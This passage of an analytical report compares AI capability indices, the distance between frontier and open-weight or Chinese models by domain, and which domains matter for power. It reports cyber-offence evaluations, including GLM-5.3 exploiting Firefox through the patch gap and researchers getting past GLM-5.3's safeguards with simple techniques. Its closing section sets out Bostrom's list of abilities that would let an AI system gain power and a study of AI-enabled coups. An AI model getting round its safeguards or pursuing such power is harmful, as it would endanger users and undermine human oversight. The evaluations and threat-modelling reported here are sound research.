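Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that its method needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out benchmarks with chess-style ratings. Epoch AI therefore could not have used GDPval-AA in that form, though it was the largest component of Artificial Analysis' index. OpenAI's launch announcement highlighted near-perfect scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, but Artificial Analysis' index included none of the three.

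The scores also come from different sources. Artificial Analysis runs its tests itself, whereas Epoch AI combines its own runs with independent leaderboards and figures from developers. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, which could have raised Astra's score at launch. But Epoch AI later estimated a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, which suggests that Astra's lead on that index did not depend only on the results available at launch.

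Both organisations scored software separately, and both put Anthropic slightly ahead. On 3 September, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 70 to 67 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, a lead small enough that regrading could remove it. The organisations disagreed about the totals because they combined software with different measures.

### A different order the next day

On 4 September, the day after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its index with version 4.2. Although no model had changed, Astra went from level with GPT-5.6 Sol to four points ahead of it, and Meta went from ahead of OpenAI to behind it.

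The new version added AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects, and GDP.pdf, which tests them on questions about visual documents. It dropped GPQA Diamond, whose top scores had become too high to separate the best models, and halved the weight of GDPval-AA. We can estimate the effects of these changes from the published differences between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each effect in the table is the difference in score multiplied by the test's weight. Artificial Analysis converts a chess-style rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so 80 rating points equal four percentage points.

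| Test | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Weight and effect, 3 September | Weight and effect, 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge, correct answers | +4 points | 8%: +0.3 | 10%: +0.4 |
| Factual knowledge, avoiding wrong guesses | +41 points | 4%: +1.6 | 5%: +2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +6 points | 12%: +0.7 | 10%: +0.6 |
| GDPval-AA | −80 rating points | 20%: −0.8 | 10%: −0.4 |
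| Banking support, scientific code and long texts | About −2.5 points each | 28%: −0.7 | 20%: −0.5 |
| AA-Briefcase | +85 rating points | Not included | 15%: +0.6 |
| GDP.pdf | +5 points | Not included | 10%: +0.5 |
| Sum, before rounding | | +1.2 | +3.3 |

By this estimate, the new tests and weights account for about two of the four points Astra gained over its predecessor. The rest must come from the remaining tests, improvements to the grading, and rounding.

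Over the next eight weeks, further versions turned Fable 5.1's five-point lead over Astra into a deficit:

| Version (2026) | Main changes | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, 3 September | | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, 4 September | Added office projects and visual documents | First | Second |
| 4.3, later in September | Harder command-line tasks; automated office processes replaced banking support | 53 | 53 |
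| 5.0, 27 October | New tests of coding and scientific research; dropped GDPval-AA and two others | 55 or less | 57 |

The last row gives an upper limit for Fable 5.1 because Artificial Analysis placed another OpenAI model third with 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra. The new versions also moved Astra past Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 had led with 63 in August, compared with Astra's 61 at launch, but by version 4.3 Opus 5 had 51 and Astra had 53.

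Smaller updates had much less effect. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the AI models that grade three of its tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top of the ranking. But Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, enough to move up several places where scores are close together.

Artificial Analysis had good reasons for changing the tests. Some had become too easy, and developers can train for public questions. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of the index in June, 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5.0. The company says it had planned the changes for months and delayed them to keep the index stable during major launches.

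Artificial Analysis added AA-Briefcase to the index the day after publishing Astra's gain on that test, so it knew which models would benefit. There is no sign that it meant to favour OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 stayed in first place, but a ranking is more convincing if its publisher chooses the tests before seeing the results. Artificial Analysis could announce the next version of the index before testing the next models, or publish the old and new versions side by side for a month.

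### How much is mathematics worth?

A weighted average needs an exchange rate between domains. Take Astra's domain scores, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, and compare them with those of a rival that has Fable 5.1's software score of 167 and an invented mathematics score of 164. If mathematics has weight w and software has the rest, the totals are

Astra: 170w + 164(1 − w) = 164 + 6w

Rival: 164w + 167(1 − w) = 167 − 3w

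Astra's lead in the combined score is 9w − 3 points, where w is the share of the total given to mathematics, so Astra is ahead only if mathematics counts for more than a third. With equal weights, Astra leads by 1.5 points, but if mathematics counts for a quarter, the rival leads by 0.75.

The one-third threshold is the software gap divided by the sum of the two gaps, 3 / (3 + 6). If the rival had scored 168 in mathematics, the threshold would be 3 / (3 + 2), or 60%, and most people would probably put the rival first. A developer with a very large lead in one domain and a slight deficit in the other comes first under most weights, but when the gaps are similar in size, the order depends on the choice of weights.

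Artificial Analysis chooses and publishes its weights, while Epoch AI's statistical method sets the weights in the ECI, giving more to benchmarks that carry more information about general capability. In a simple fit where every score has the same margin of error and the model scores near 50%, a benchmark's influence grows with the square of its slope, so one whose scores rise twice as steeply with capability as another's counts four times as much. This is sensible for estimating a shared ability precisely. But a benchmark's steepness does not measure how much anyone values mathematics, so readers cannot use the ECI to decide whether Astra's strength in mathematics outweighs its weakness in software.

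### Scales, ceilings and missing results

A test's published weight can be a poor guide to its influence on an index, because that influence also depends on how widely models' scores differ. In the 3 September comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the component with the smallest weight had the largest effect. Astra gave a wrong answer in 51% of the cases where it did not know the right one, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a weight of 4%, that 41-point improvement was worth 1.6 points in the index, twice as much as the change on GDPval-AA, which has a weight of 20%.

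How ratings are converted into scores matters as much as how the tests are weighted. In an ordinary rating system, a model that leads another by 200 points wins about 76% of their comparisons. The method in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* divides AA-Briefcase ratings by 2,000 and gives the test a weight of 15%, so that lead is worth 1.5 points in the index. There is no correct divisor, and few people who quote the index will know that it uses one. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead worth three points.

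An index can also hide part of a lead when some of its tests become too easy. Suppose an index averages ten tests, and one developer leads another by five points on each. If both developers later score 98% on five of the tests, the lead in the index falls to 2.5 points. Replacing those five with harder tests could restore it to five. A reader comparing the two versions would think the leader had pulled away, when the new tests had only made an existing difference visible again.

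The ECI handles ceilings better because the value it gives a percentage point depends on where the score falls. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 51% on a benchmark implies a gain of 0.4 ECI points, while a rise from 98% to 99% implies a gain of seven. One lucky answer near the ceiling could therefore imply a large gain in capability, so the method has to give such results little weight. Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 shows that it is very good at mathematics but gives little information about how good.

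Missing results can also change a model's general score. Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks, but models are not all tested on the same ones. Consider a hypothetical model that would score 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 160 on software benchmarks alone, with all benchmarks equally informative. Its general score would be about 167.5 with three mathematics results and one software result, but about 162.5 with one mathematics result and three software results. That five-point difference is more than twice Astra's September lead over Fable 5.1.

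The method adjusts for differences in benchmark difficulty, so a model does not lose points for being tested on harder benchmarks. It cannot fully adjust for a model being tested mostly on benchmarks that suit it. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running benchmarks itself and using leaderboards that publish both good and bad results.

A blocked answer is also a kind of missing result, and evaluators handle it differently. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 in June with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and Fable 5.1's September scores also included a fallback. GDPx counts a blocked task as a failure. Scoring with a fallback is closer to what a customer who has one would get, while counting blocked tasks as failures is closer to what the model delivers by itself. Anthropic's ranking could change by several places depending on which method an evaluator uses.

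### When strengths cancel out weaknesses

When scores are averaged, a developer can make up for a weakness in one domain with a large enough strength in another. Suppose one model scores 90 in software and 40 in mathematics, and another scores 64 in both. The uneven model has the higher average, 65 compared with 64. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, penalises unevenness and reverses the order, giving the uneven model 60 and the balanced one 64.

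The better formula depends on how people will use the models. If a company can send each task to a different model, it needs only the best score in each domain, and it does not matter that its software model is bad at mathematics. A weak domain matters more when one agent handles a whole project, because a single failed step may ruin the project. In that case, even the geometric mean may give too little weight to the weak domain, and the lowest score may be a better measure.

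The same problem occurs within a single test. AutomationBench-AA tests agents on office processes that span several business applications. A model gets partial credit for completing some of the objectives, but no credit if it breaks a rule. Astra scored 68.5% when Artificial Analysis tested it in September, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of processes. Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%. Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but the rate of full completion matters more to a business that wants to leave the process unattended.

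A high overall score is also weak evidence that a model is good enough for a job. In November, Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index.

The total also leaves out cost. When Fable 5.1 and Astra tied at 53, Fable 5.1 cost an average of $7.63 per task, more than twice Astra's $3.26. Score and cost also vary with the effort setting of a single model. In October, Artificial Analysis gave the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, 58 points at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which cost a tenth as much. That low-effort score was 20 points below GPT-6.1 Sol's at maximum effort, though GPT-6.1 Sol cost only slightly more than Opus 5.5 at low effort.

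### Counting wins instead of averaging points

One way to avoid the problem of scales is to ignore the size of each gap and count wins. The developer that is better in more domains then ranks higher. This works for two developers, but with three it can fail completely. Add a third invented developer, Cedar, to Alder and Birch, and give them new scores in three domains:

| | Software engineering | Mathematics | Visual tasks | Average |
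|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Birch | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Cedar | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |

Birch beats Alder in mathematics and visual tasks, Cedar beats Birch in software and visual tasks, and Alder beats Cedar in software and mathematics. Each developer beats one rival and loses to the other by two domains to one, so there is no leader. A newspaper that compared only Alder and Birch could accurately report that Birch was ahead, while one that compared only Alder and Cedar could report that Alder was.

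If developers are compared by their average rank across tests, a newcomer can reverse the order of two others whose results have not changed. Suppose Alder beats Birch on three tests and loses on two. Alder's ranks add up to 7 and Birch's to 8, so Alder has the better average. Cedar then enters, finishing last on the first three tests and between Birch and Alder on the other two. Alder drops from second to third on those two, which raises its total to 9. Birch's total is still 8, so Birch is now ahead.

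The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. In Arrow's theorem, voters rank candidates and a rule combines their rankings into one. Here the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates. Arrow set four conditions:

- The rule produces a consistent overall ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
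- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- No single test decides every comparison regardless of the others.

With three or more models, no rule meets all four conditions. Counting wins fails the first, because it can produce a circle. Averaging ranks fails the third, as the Alder example showed when Cedar was added.

The theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but the order of the models on each test, so it does not imply that every composite index is arbitrary. Benchmarks also measure how far apart the models are. Alder's average score of 60 does not change when Cedar enters, so a fixed weighted average passes a version of the third condition. But the sizes of the gaps help only if they are comparable across tests. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's result still holds if each voter's scores have meaningful gaps but the voters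 share no common unit. An index that averages scores therefore falls outside the theorem by assuming how many points in software are equivalent to, say, ten points in mathematics, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing that number.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that rankings will often go in circles, because it covers every conceivable set of results. Models mostly rank in a similar order across real benchmarks because of the general factor. Conflicts arise mainly among a few close rivals at the top, which is the part of the ranking people care about most.

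*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, 2024) measured how much the overall order of models moved after changes that ought to be irrelevant, in seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The orders were often very unstable. The more the best models differed from task to task within a benchmark, the more sensitive its overall ranking was. An index can therefore be stable because its tests all measure much the same thing, and adding new domains to make it more representative will tend to make it less stable.

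Some evaluators try to limit how much new models affect older models' scores. When Artificial Analysis adds a model, it freezes the model's AA-Briefcase rating for use in the index, so models added later cannot change that rating. Epoch AI instead lets old scores change so that they reflect all the available evidence.

### What a single figure does well

Combining tests reduces noise, so a composite is much better than any single test at detecting a small overall difference between models. If chance typically moved a model's score on each component of Artificial Analysis' current index by three points, independently of the others, it would typically move the total by only one point under the published weights. The difference between two models' totals would vary by about 1.4 points, so the one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra in October would still be too small to trust.

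A good composite also allows comparisons over long periods, whereas a single test stops being useful once models score near its maximum. The ECI puts old and new benchmarks on one scale by using models tested on both. Artificial Analysis' main index is not suited to long-term comparisons. Fable 5.1 fell from 66 to 53 within a month because a new version of the index used harder tests, and someone who missed the version change might think the model had become worse. In October the company launched a separate Progress Index to track capability on one continuous scale.

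Single figures also help predict results on tests they don't include, as Zhu's predictions of hidden benchmarks showed. Someone who needs a model for unpredictable work and has no time to test several should start with one near the top of a composite index.

The best argument for a single figure, though, may be that it limits how selectively developers can present their results. With enough tests, nearly every developer can find one that it leads and advertise that. OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model and as the best at computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. If evaluators published only long tables of results, developers' marketing departments would summarise them, whereas developers can't choose the evidence in an independent index with fixed tests.

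These reasons justify calculating a composite index, but not publishing it alone. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't remove the effects of test choice. Zhu's predictions also covered models that differ far more in overall ability than the leading developers' models do.

### Better ways to report a profile

The simplest improvement is a short table of results by domain, with the date, test and margin for each. In his gallery of language-model designs, Raschka prints Artificial Analysis' total for each model, with a profile across knowledge work, coding, science and general ability underneath. The extra line shows whether two models with the same total have different strengths. But each domain score relies on only a few tests, so it is noisier than the total. A table without margins of error would encourage readers to make too much of small differences.

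An overall comparison could give a range instead of a single lead. In the example with Astra's published scores and an invented mathematics score for its rival, Astra leads by 9w − 3 points, where w is the weight given to mathematics. If reasonable people might choose any weight from 20% to 60%, Astra could be anywhere from 1.2 points behind to 2.4 points ahead. Because this range includes zero, neither developer has a secure overall lead. If the range were two to five points, Astra would clearly lead despite disagreement about the weights.

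Between 3 September and 27 October, versions of Artificial Analysis' index put Fable 5.1 anywhere from five points ahead of Astra to about two points behind, depending on what the company judged worth testing. The versions use different scales, so the sizes of these gaps are not strictly comparable, but the change in which model led is informative. Any claim about which model was ahead overall in that period should have included the version number.

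An evaluator could also list the undominated developers, meaning those that no rival matches or beats in every domain, without ranking them. This needs no weights, but any developer that is the sole leader in even one domain makes the list, and five developers each led at least one of the nine tests in the October index. With enough tests, almost every serious competitor would qualify. The list becomes more useful if it ignores differences that chance could explain.

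A stricter list would include only developers that come first under some set of weights. Suppose a third developer scored 166 in mathematics and 165 in software. Neither Astra, with 170 and 164, nor the rival, with 164 and 167, beats it in both domains. But its weighted average exceeds Astra's only if mathematics gets less than 20% of the weight, and exceeds the rival's only if mathematics gets more than 50%. No weight satisfies both conditions, so nobody who ranks by a weighted average would put this developer first. It could still be a sensible choice for someone who wants to avoid a weak domain.

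When people need a single ranking, its weights should follow from a stated purpose. Kan and colleagues chose the domains of GDPx on the theory that early AI revenue will be concentrated in them, so a reader who rejects the theory knows to discount the ranking. Artificial Analysis partly follows this approach by publishing indexes for particular fields, but they overlap a great deal. The legal, medical, engineering and economics indexes share four tests: one of factual knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase. The economics index adds only a test of long texts. A model that does well on the shared tests will look good in all four fields, even if it is much better at engineering than at law.

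A newspaper could have reported the September results without naming one overall leader. GPT-6 Astra had set a record in mathematics, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored three points higher than Astra in software engineering on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI's overall index ranked Astra higher, while Artificial Analysis' ranked Fable 5.1 higher, largely because the two indices tested different things.

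## Does the distance to the followers depend on the domain?

People usually measure the gap between frontier developers and their followers in months, as in "Chinese models are seven months behind". The gap is the time from when a frontier model first reaches a score to when a follower's model matches it.

Some claims are about Chinese models and others about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two groups differ. OpenAI, Google and Amazon have released open-weight models, while Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max closed, so customers can use it only through a service.

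Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier on the ECI by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points since January.

Based on its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated on 1 May that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, was similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a delay of about six months. Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

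The choice of domains probably explains part of why Epoch AI estimates a gap of four months and CAISI estimates eight. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, whereas the general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity. CAISI also uses some private tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models only two months old.

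China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the US-China gap at around 3% in October, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gave 2.7% in April. These percentages are less useful than a gap in months, because a percentage depends on where the scale starts. For example, eight ECI points are 5% of GPT-5.5's score of 158, but they would be 14% if Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower.

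### CAISI's results by domain

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with three American models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows the best American score on each test.

| Domain | Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 97.8% | GPT-5.5, 98.7% | 0.9 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | GPT-5.5, 100% | 1.4 |
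| Science | GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | GPT-5.5, 95.5% | 4.1 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74.5% | Mythos Preview, 83.0% | 8.5 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 75.3% | Mythos Preview, 89.6% | 14.3 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 41.7% | Mythos Preview, 80.1% | 38.4 |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | GPT-5.5, 70.5% | 31.2 |
| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench | 21.4% | Mythos Preview, 57.2% | 35.8 |

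GLM-5.2 was nearly level in mathematics, but these tests use advanced high-school problems and every model scored at least 95%, so they can't show whether GLM-5.2 had also caught up in research-level mathematics. CAISI ran the tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, which is more than the gap between the models. In science, the four-point gap on GPQA Diamond could easily be due to chance.

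The two software tests give very different impressions of how far behind the followers are. SWE-bench Verified is public, while PortBench is a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another language. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 was far behind even Opus 4.6, which scored 60% and was four months older.

Later Chinese models have done better in software. KrASIA reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. Kimi K3.1 Pro later had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

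Followers are also competitive at long office assignments. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was rated above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon but 134 points below Claude Sonnet 5.5. With that gap, evaluators would prefer Sonnet's work to Kimi's in about 68% of comparisons. Converting the gap into months would require knowing when an American model first reached Kimi's rating.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

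In cybersecurity, how far the followers trail depends on the task. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier overall when Moonshot announced it on 16 July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

Kimi K3 did much worse a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are all in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

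The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, but it was further behind in reliability, succeeding in one of ten attempts while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven.

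GLM-5.3, released in August, was level with the frontier at finding software flaws but behind at exploiting them, so a general claim that Chinese AI has caught up in cybersecurity could mislead. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding vulnerabilities, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, it completed 130 attack-development tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

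Evaluators have also estimated the delay in cybersecurity as a whole. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a delay of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that, on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, GLM-5.3 is at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

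The closed frontier has since moved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI has not yet reported results for other developers' models on this network, so the followers' current distance from the frontier on attacks of this difficulty is unknown.

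### GLM-5.3 against Firefox

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 30 October 2026) reports the results of Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on a real browser. The attack used the "patch gap", the period after a developer publishes a security fix but before users receive it. An attacker can study the fix to identify the flaw, then attack people whose browsers still have it.

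GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to attack each Firefox version and could use only information available when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. It diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and combined several flaws, with no human help during the attack.

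The $1,000 does not include preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to do some of this work, but could reuse it for each new version.

The six successes are also not fully independent. The attacks on the most recent versions used a separate, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's normal protections. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make further attacks harder. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though the researchers spent about $100,000 on computing.

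The experiment shows that GLM-5.3 is good enough for a serious attack on Firefox, a browser with 200 million users. Once a follower can do that, those users are at risk however far ahead the frontier is. The experiment does not measure how far GLM-5.3 is behind the frontier, because no closed model attempted the same attacks under the same conditions. A leading closed model might have broken into Chrome as well, or done the Firefox attacks for $100.

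The open-weight model may even be the better one for someone who wants to attack a browser, since the public can't switch off closed models' safeguards as evaluators do. Ament and colleagues described their task to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, and it never refused. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues' experience supports their finding.

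### The same gap can mean different delays

A gap in points becomes a delay only when we know how fast the frontier is moving:

delay in months = gap in points / frontier's improvement in points per month

Suppose the invented developer Alder leads in two domains, and a follower called Elm is 12 points behind in both.

| | Cybersecurity | Contract law |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's score | 80 | 80 |
| Elm's score | 68 | 68 |
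| Frontier's improvement per month | 6 points | 1 point |
| Elm's delay | 2 months | 12 months |

Elm's average delay of seven months is correct, but relying on it would be a mistake for someone who cares about a single domain. Suppose that Elm keeps improving at the frontier's pace in each domain, and that its models are free to download. A bank wants to secure its systems before criminals can download a model as good at hacking as Alder's is today. If it plans on seven months, it will be five months too late. A law firm that puts off buying Alder's model because it expects Elm to match it in seven months will wait a year.

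Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. An eight-point gap corresponds to about seven months at the faster pace and 16 months at the slower one.

Even when the average pace is known, a gap in points converts only roughly into a gap in time, because the frontier rises in jumps. In Epoch AI's May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5. It was six points behind the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to almost eight points, although Kimi K2.6 was still five months behind Gemini 3 Pro.

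CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that progress also moves at different speeds in different domains. The model's score gaps to the frontier were over 30 points in cybersecurity and under ten in science, yet it was about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall. This makes sense if the frontier was improving unusually fast in cybersecurity, so that a few months could produce a very large gap.

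Unlike CAISI's estimates, Epoch AI's suggest a longer lag in cybersecurity, with open-weight models four months behind in general and GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Those estimates cover different models and periods, so they don't directly contradict CAISI's. But it is still uncertain whether followers lag by more months in cybersecurity than in general.

### Why the distance is uneven

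The Chinese model GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by much more on the private PortBench (42% to 78%) than on the public SWE-bench Verified (75% to 81%). Chinese developers may train heavily for popular public tests, which could explain the difference. But it could also be normal for a weaker model, whoever made it, because OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-5.4 mini scored about the same as GLM-5.2 on both tests (41% and 73%).

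The evidence that developers choose flattering results is stronger. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and DeepSeek V4 Pro looked six months further behind on them than on the tests DeepSeek published.

Followers can also train their models on rivals' outputs, a practice called distillation. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

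Distillation could make the distance vary by domain because a follower can copy only what a rival's model will produce. American developers' safeguards block many requests for working attacks, so a model that learned mostly from their models' outputs would have few examples of exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness with exploits.

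People disagree about how much of the gap distillation explains. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, discussed the question with JS Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, in the September podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026). They also discussed what can be learned about Chinese developers' work from their job postings. Afterwards, Lambert stressed how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading.

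A crackdown on distillation could show how much followers depend on copying. If they depend on it heavily, they should fall behind most in the domains where rivals' outputs used to be easy to collect. If they don't fall behind most there, their own research must account for more of their progress. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a delay of up to nine months and blames export controls and immature Chinese chips as well as such a crackdown. With all three happening at once, a wider overall gap would not show which was responsible.

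A shortage of computing power is a good explanation for why Chinese developers are behind in general. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5. A shortage could also make the distance uneven across domains, because practice on long agent tasks uses much more computation than practice on short questions. But a shortage can't easily explain why two Chinese developers have such different profiles.

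Developers' different priorities can make the distance to the followers vary by domain. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence. Individual companies make their own choices within that policy. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also called the model's cyber abilities "emergent", which suggests that some of the improvement came from its coding training.

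The results are consistent with a deliberate effort by Z.ai to improve in this domain. In the joint British and American evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%. Less than a month after Kimi K3's release, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai may have used a more favourable setup, but a 30-point rise over its previous model in two months is probably too large for the setup alone to explain. If so, a follower that concentrates on one domain can catch up there much faster than its overall delay suggests.

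## Which domains matter most for power?

A follower that lacks the resources to catch up in every domain has to choose among them, and the best choice depends on what it wants. Image generation might bring in many customers, but it would do little for a developer, or a government behind one, that wanted power, meaning the ability to get its way even when others resist.

The strategic weight of a domain is how much power a lead in it gives. Four questions help to estimate it:

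- Do gains compound? A developer that improves at AI research may be able to use that ability to improve further, while a better picture generator does little to help build the next one.
- Do gains convert into other advantages, such as money, computing power or military strength?
- Do they work against an unwilling opponent? A burglar doesn't need the owner's consent, but a shopkeeper needs a willing customer.
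- Does another scarce input limit them? A brilliant design for a drone is worth little without a factory.

### Bostrom's superpowers and the abilities that help a coup

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential list in *Superintelligence* (2014) has six kinds of task that would help an AI system gain power. A system that is good enough at one of them has the matching "cognitive superpower".

| Superpower | Skills | What it could provide |
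|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI research and other ways of improving minds | A more intelligent system |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Distant goals, despite intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, persuasion | Human supporters, influence over organisations and states |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Stolen money and computing power, control of infrastructure |
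| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Military force, surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Skilled intellectual work | Wealth, which buys influence and hardware |

Intelligence amplification stands out on the list because a system could use it to acquire the other five. Bostrom points out that there are other routes. For example, a system that excels only at strategy might arrange for human researchers to make it more intelligent.

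Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) singles out four areas in which AI could help people seize control of a state: weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. A small group with exclusive access to AI that surpassed human experts in these areas would need fewer accomplices. For example, it could develop autonomous weapons without human engineers, or hack robots the army already uses.

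AI research isn't among the four domains because it isn't itself a means of overthrowing anyone. But Davidson and colleagues expect that once AI surpasses human experts at it, the leading project could pull far ahead of its rivals in everything else. The four also leave out commercial work, which Bostrom includes in his list because of what wealth can buy. Neither list includes mathematics or image generation, two domains where OpenAI had clear leads on benchmarks in 2026.

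Both lists concern abilities well beyond those of human experts. A three-point lead on the ECI is not a superpower, and we can't use the lists to estimate how much power it gives. They are more useful for deciding which domains to watch.

### Comparing the domains

| Domain | Do gains compound? | What they convert into | Against an unwilling opponent? | Other scarce inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
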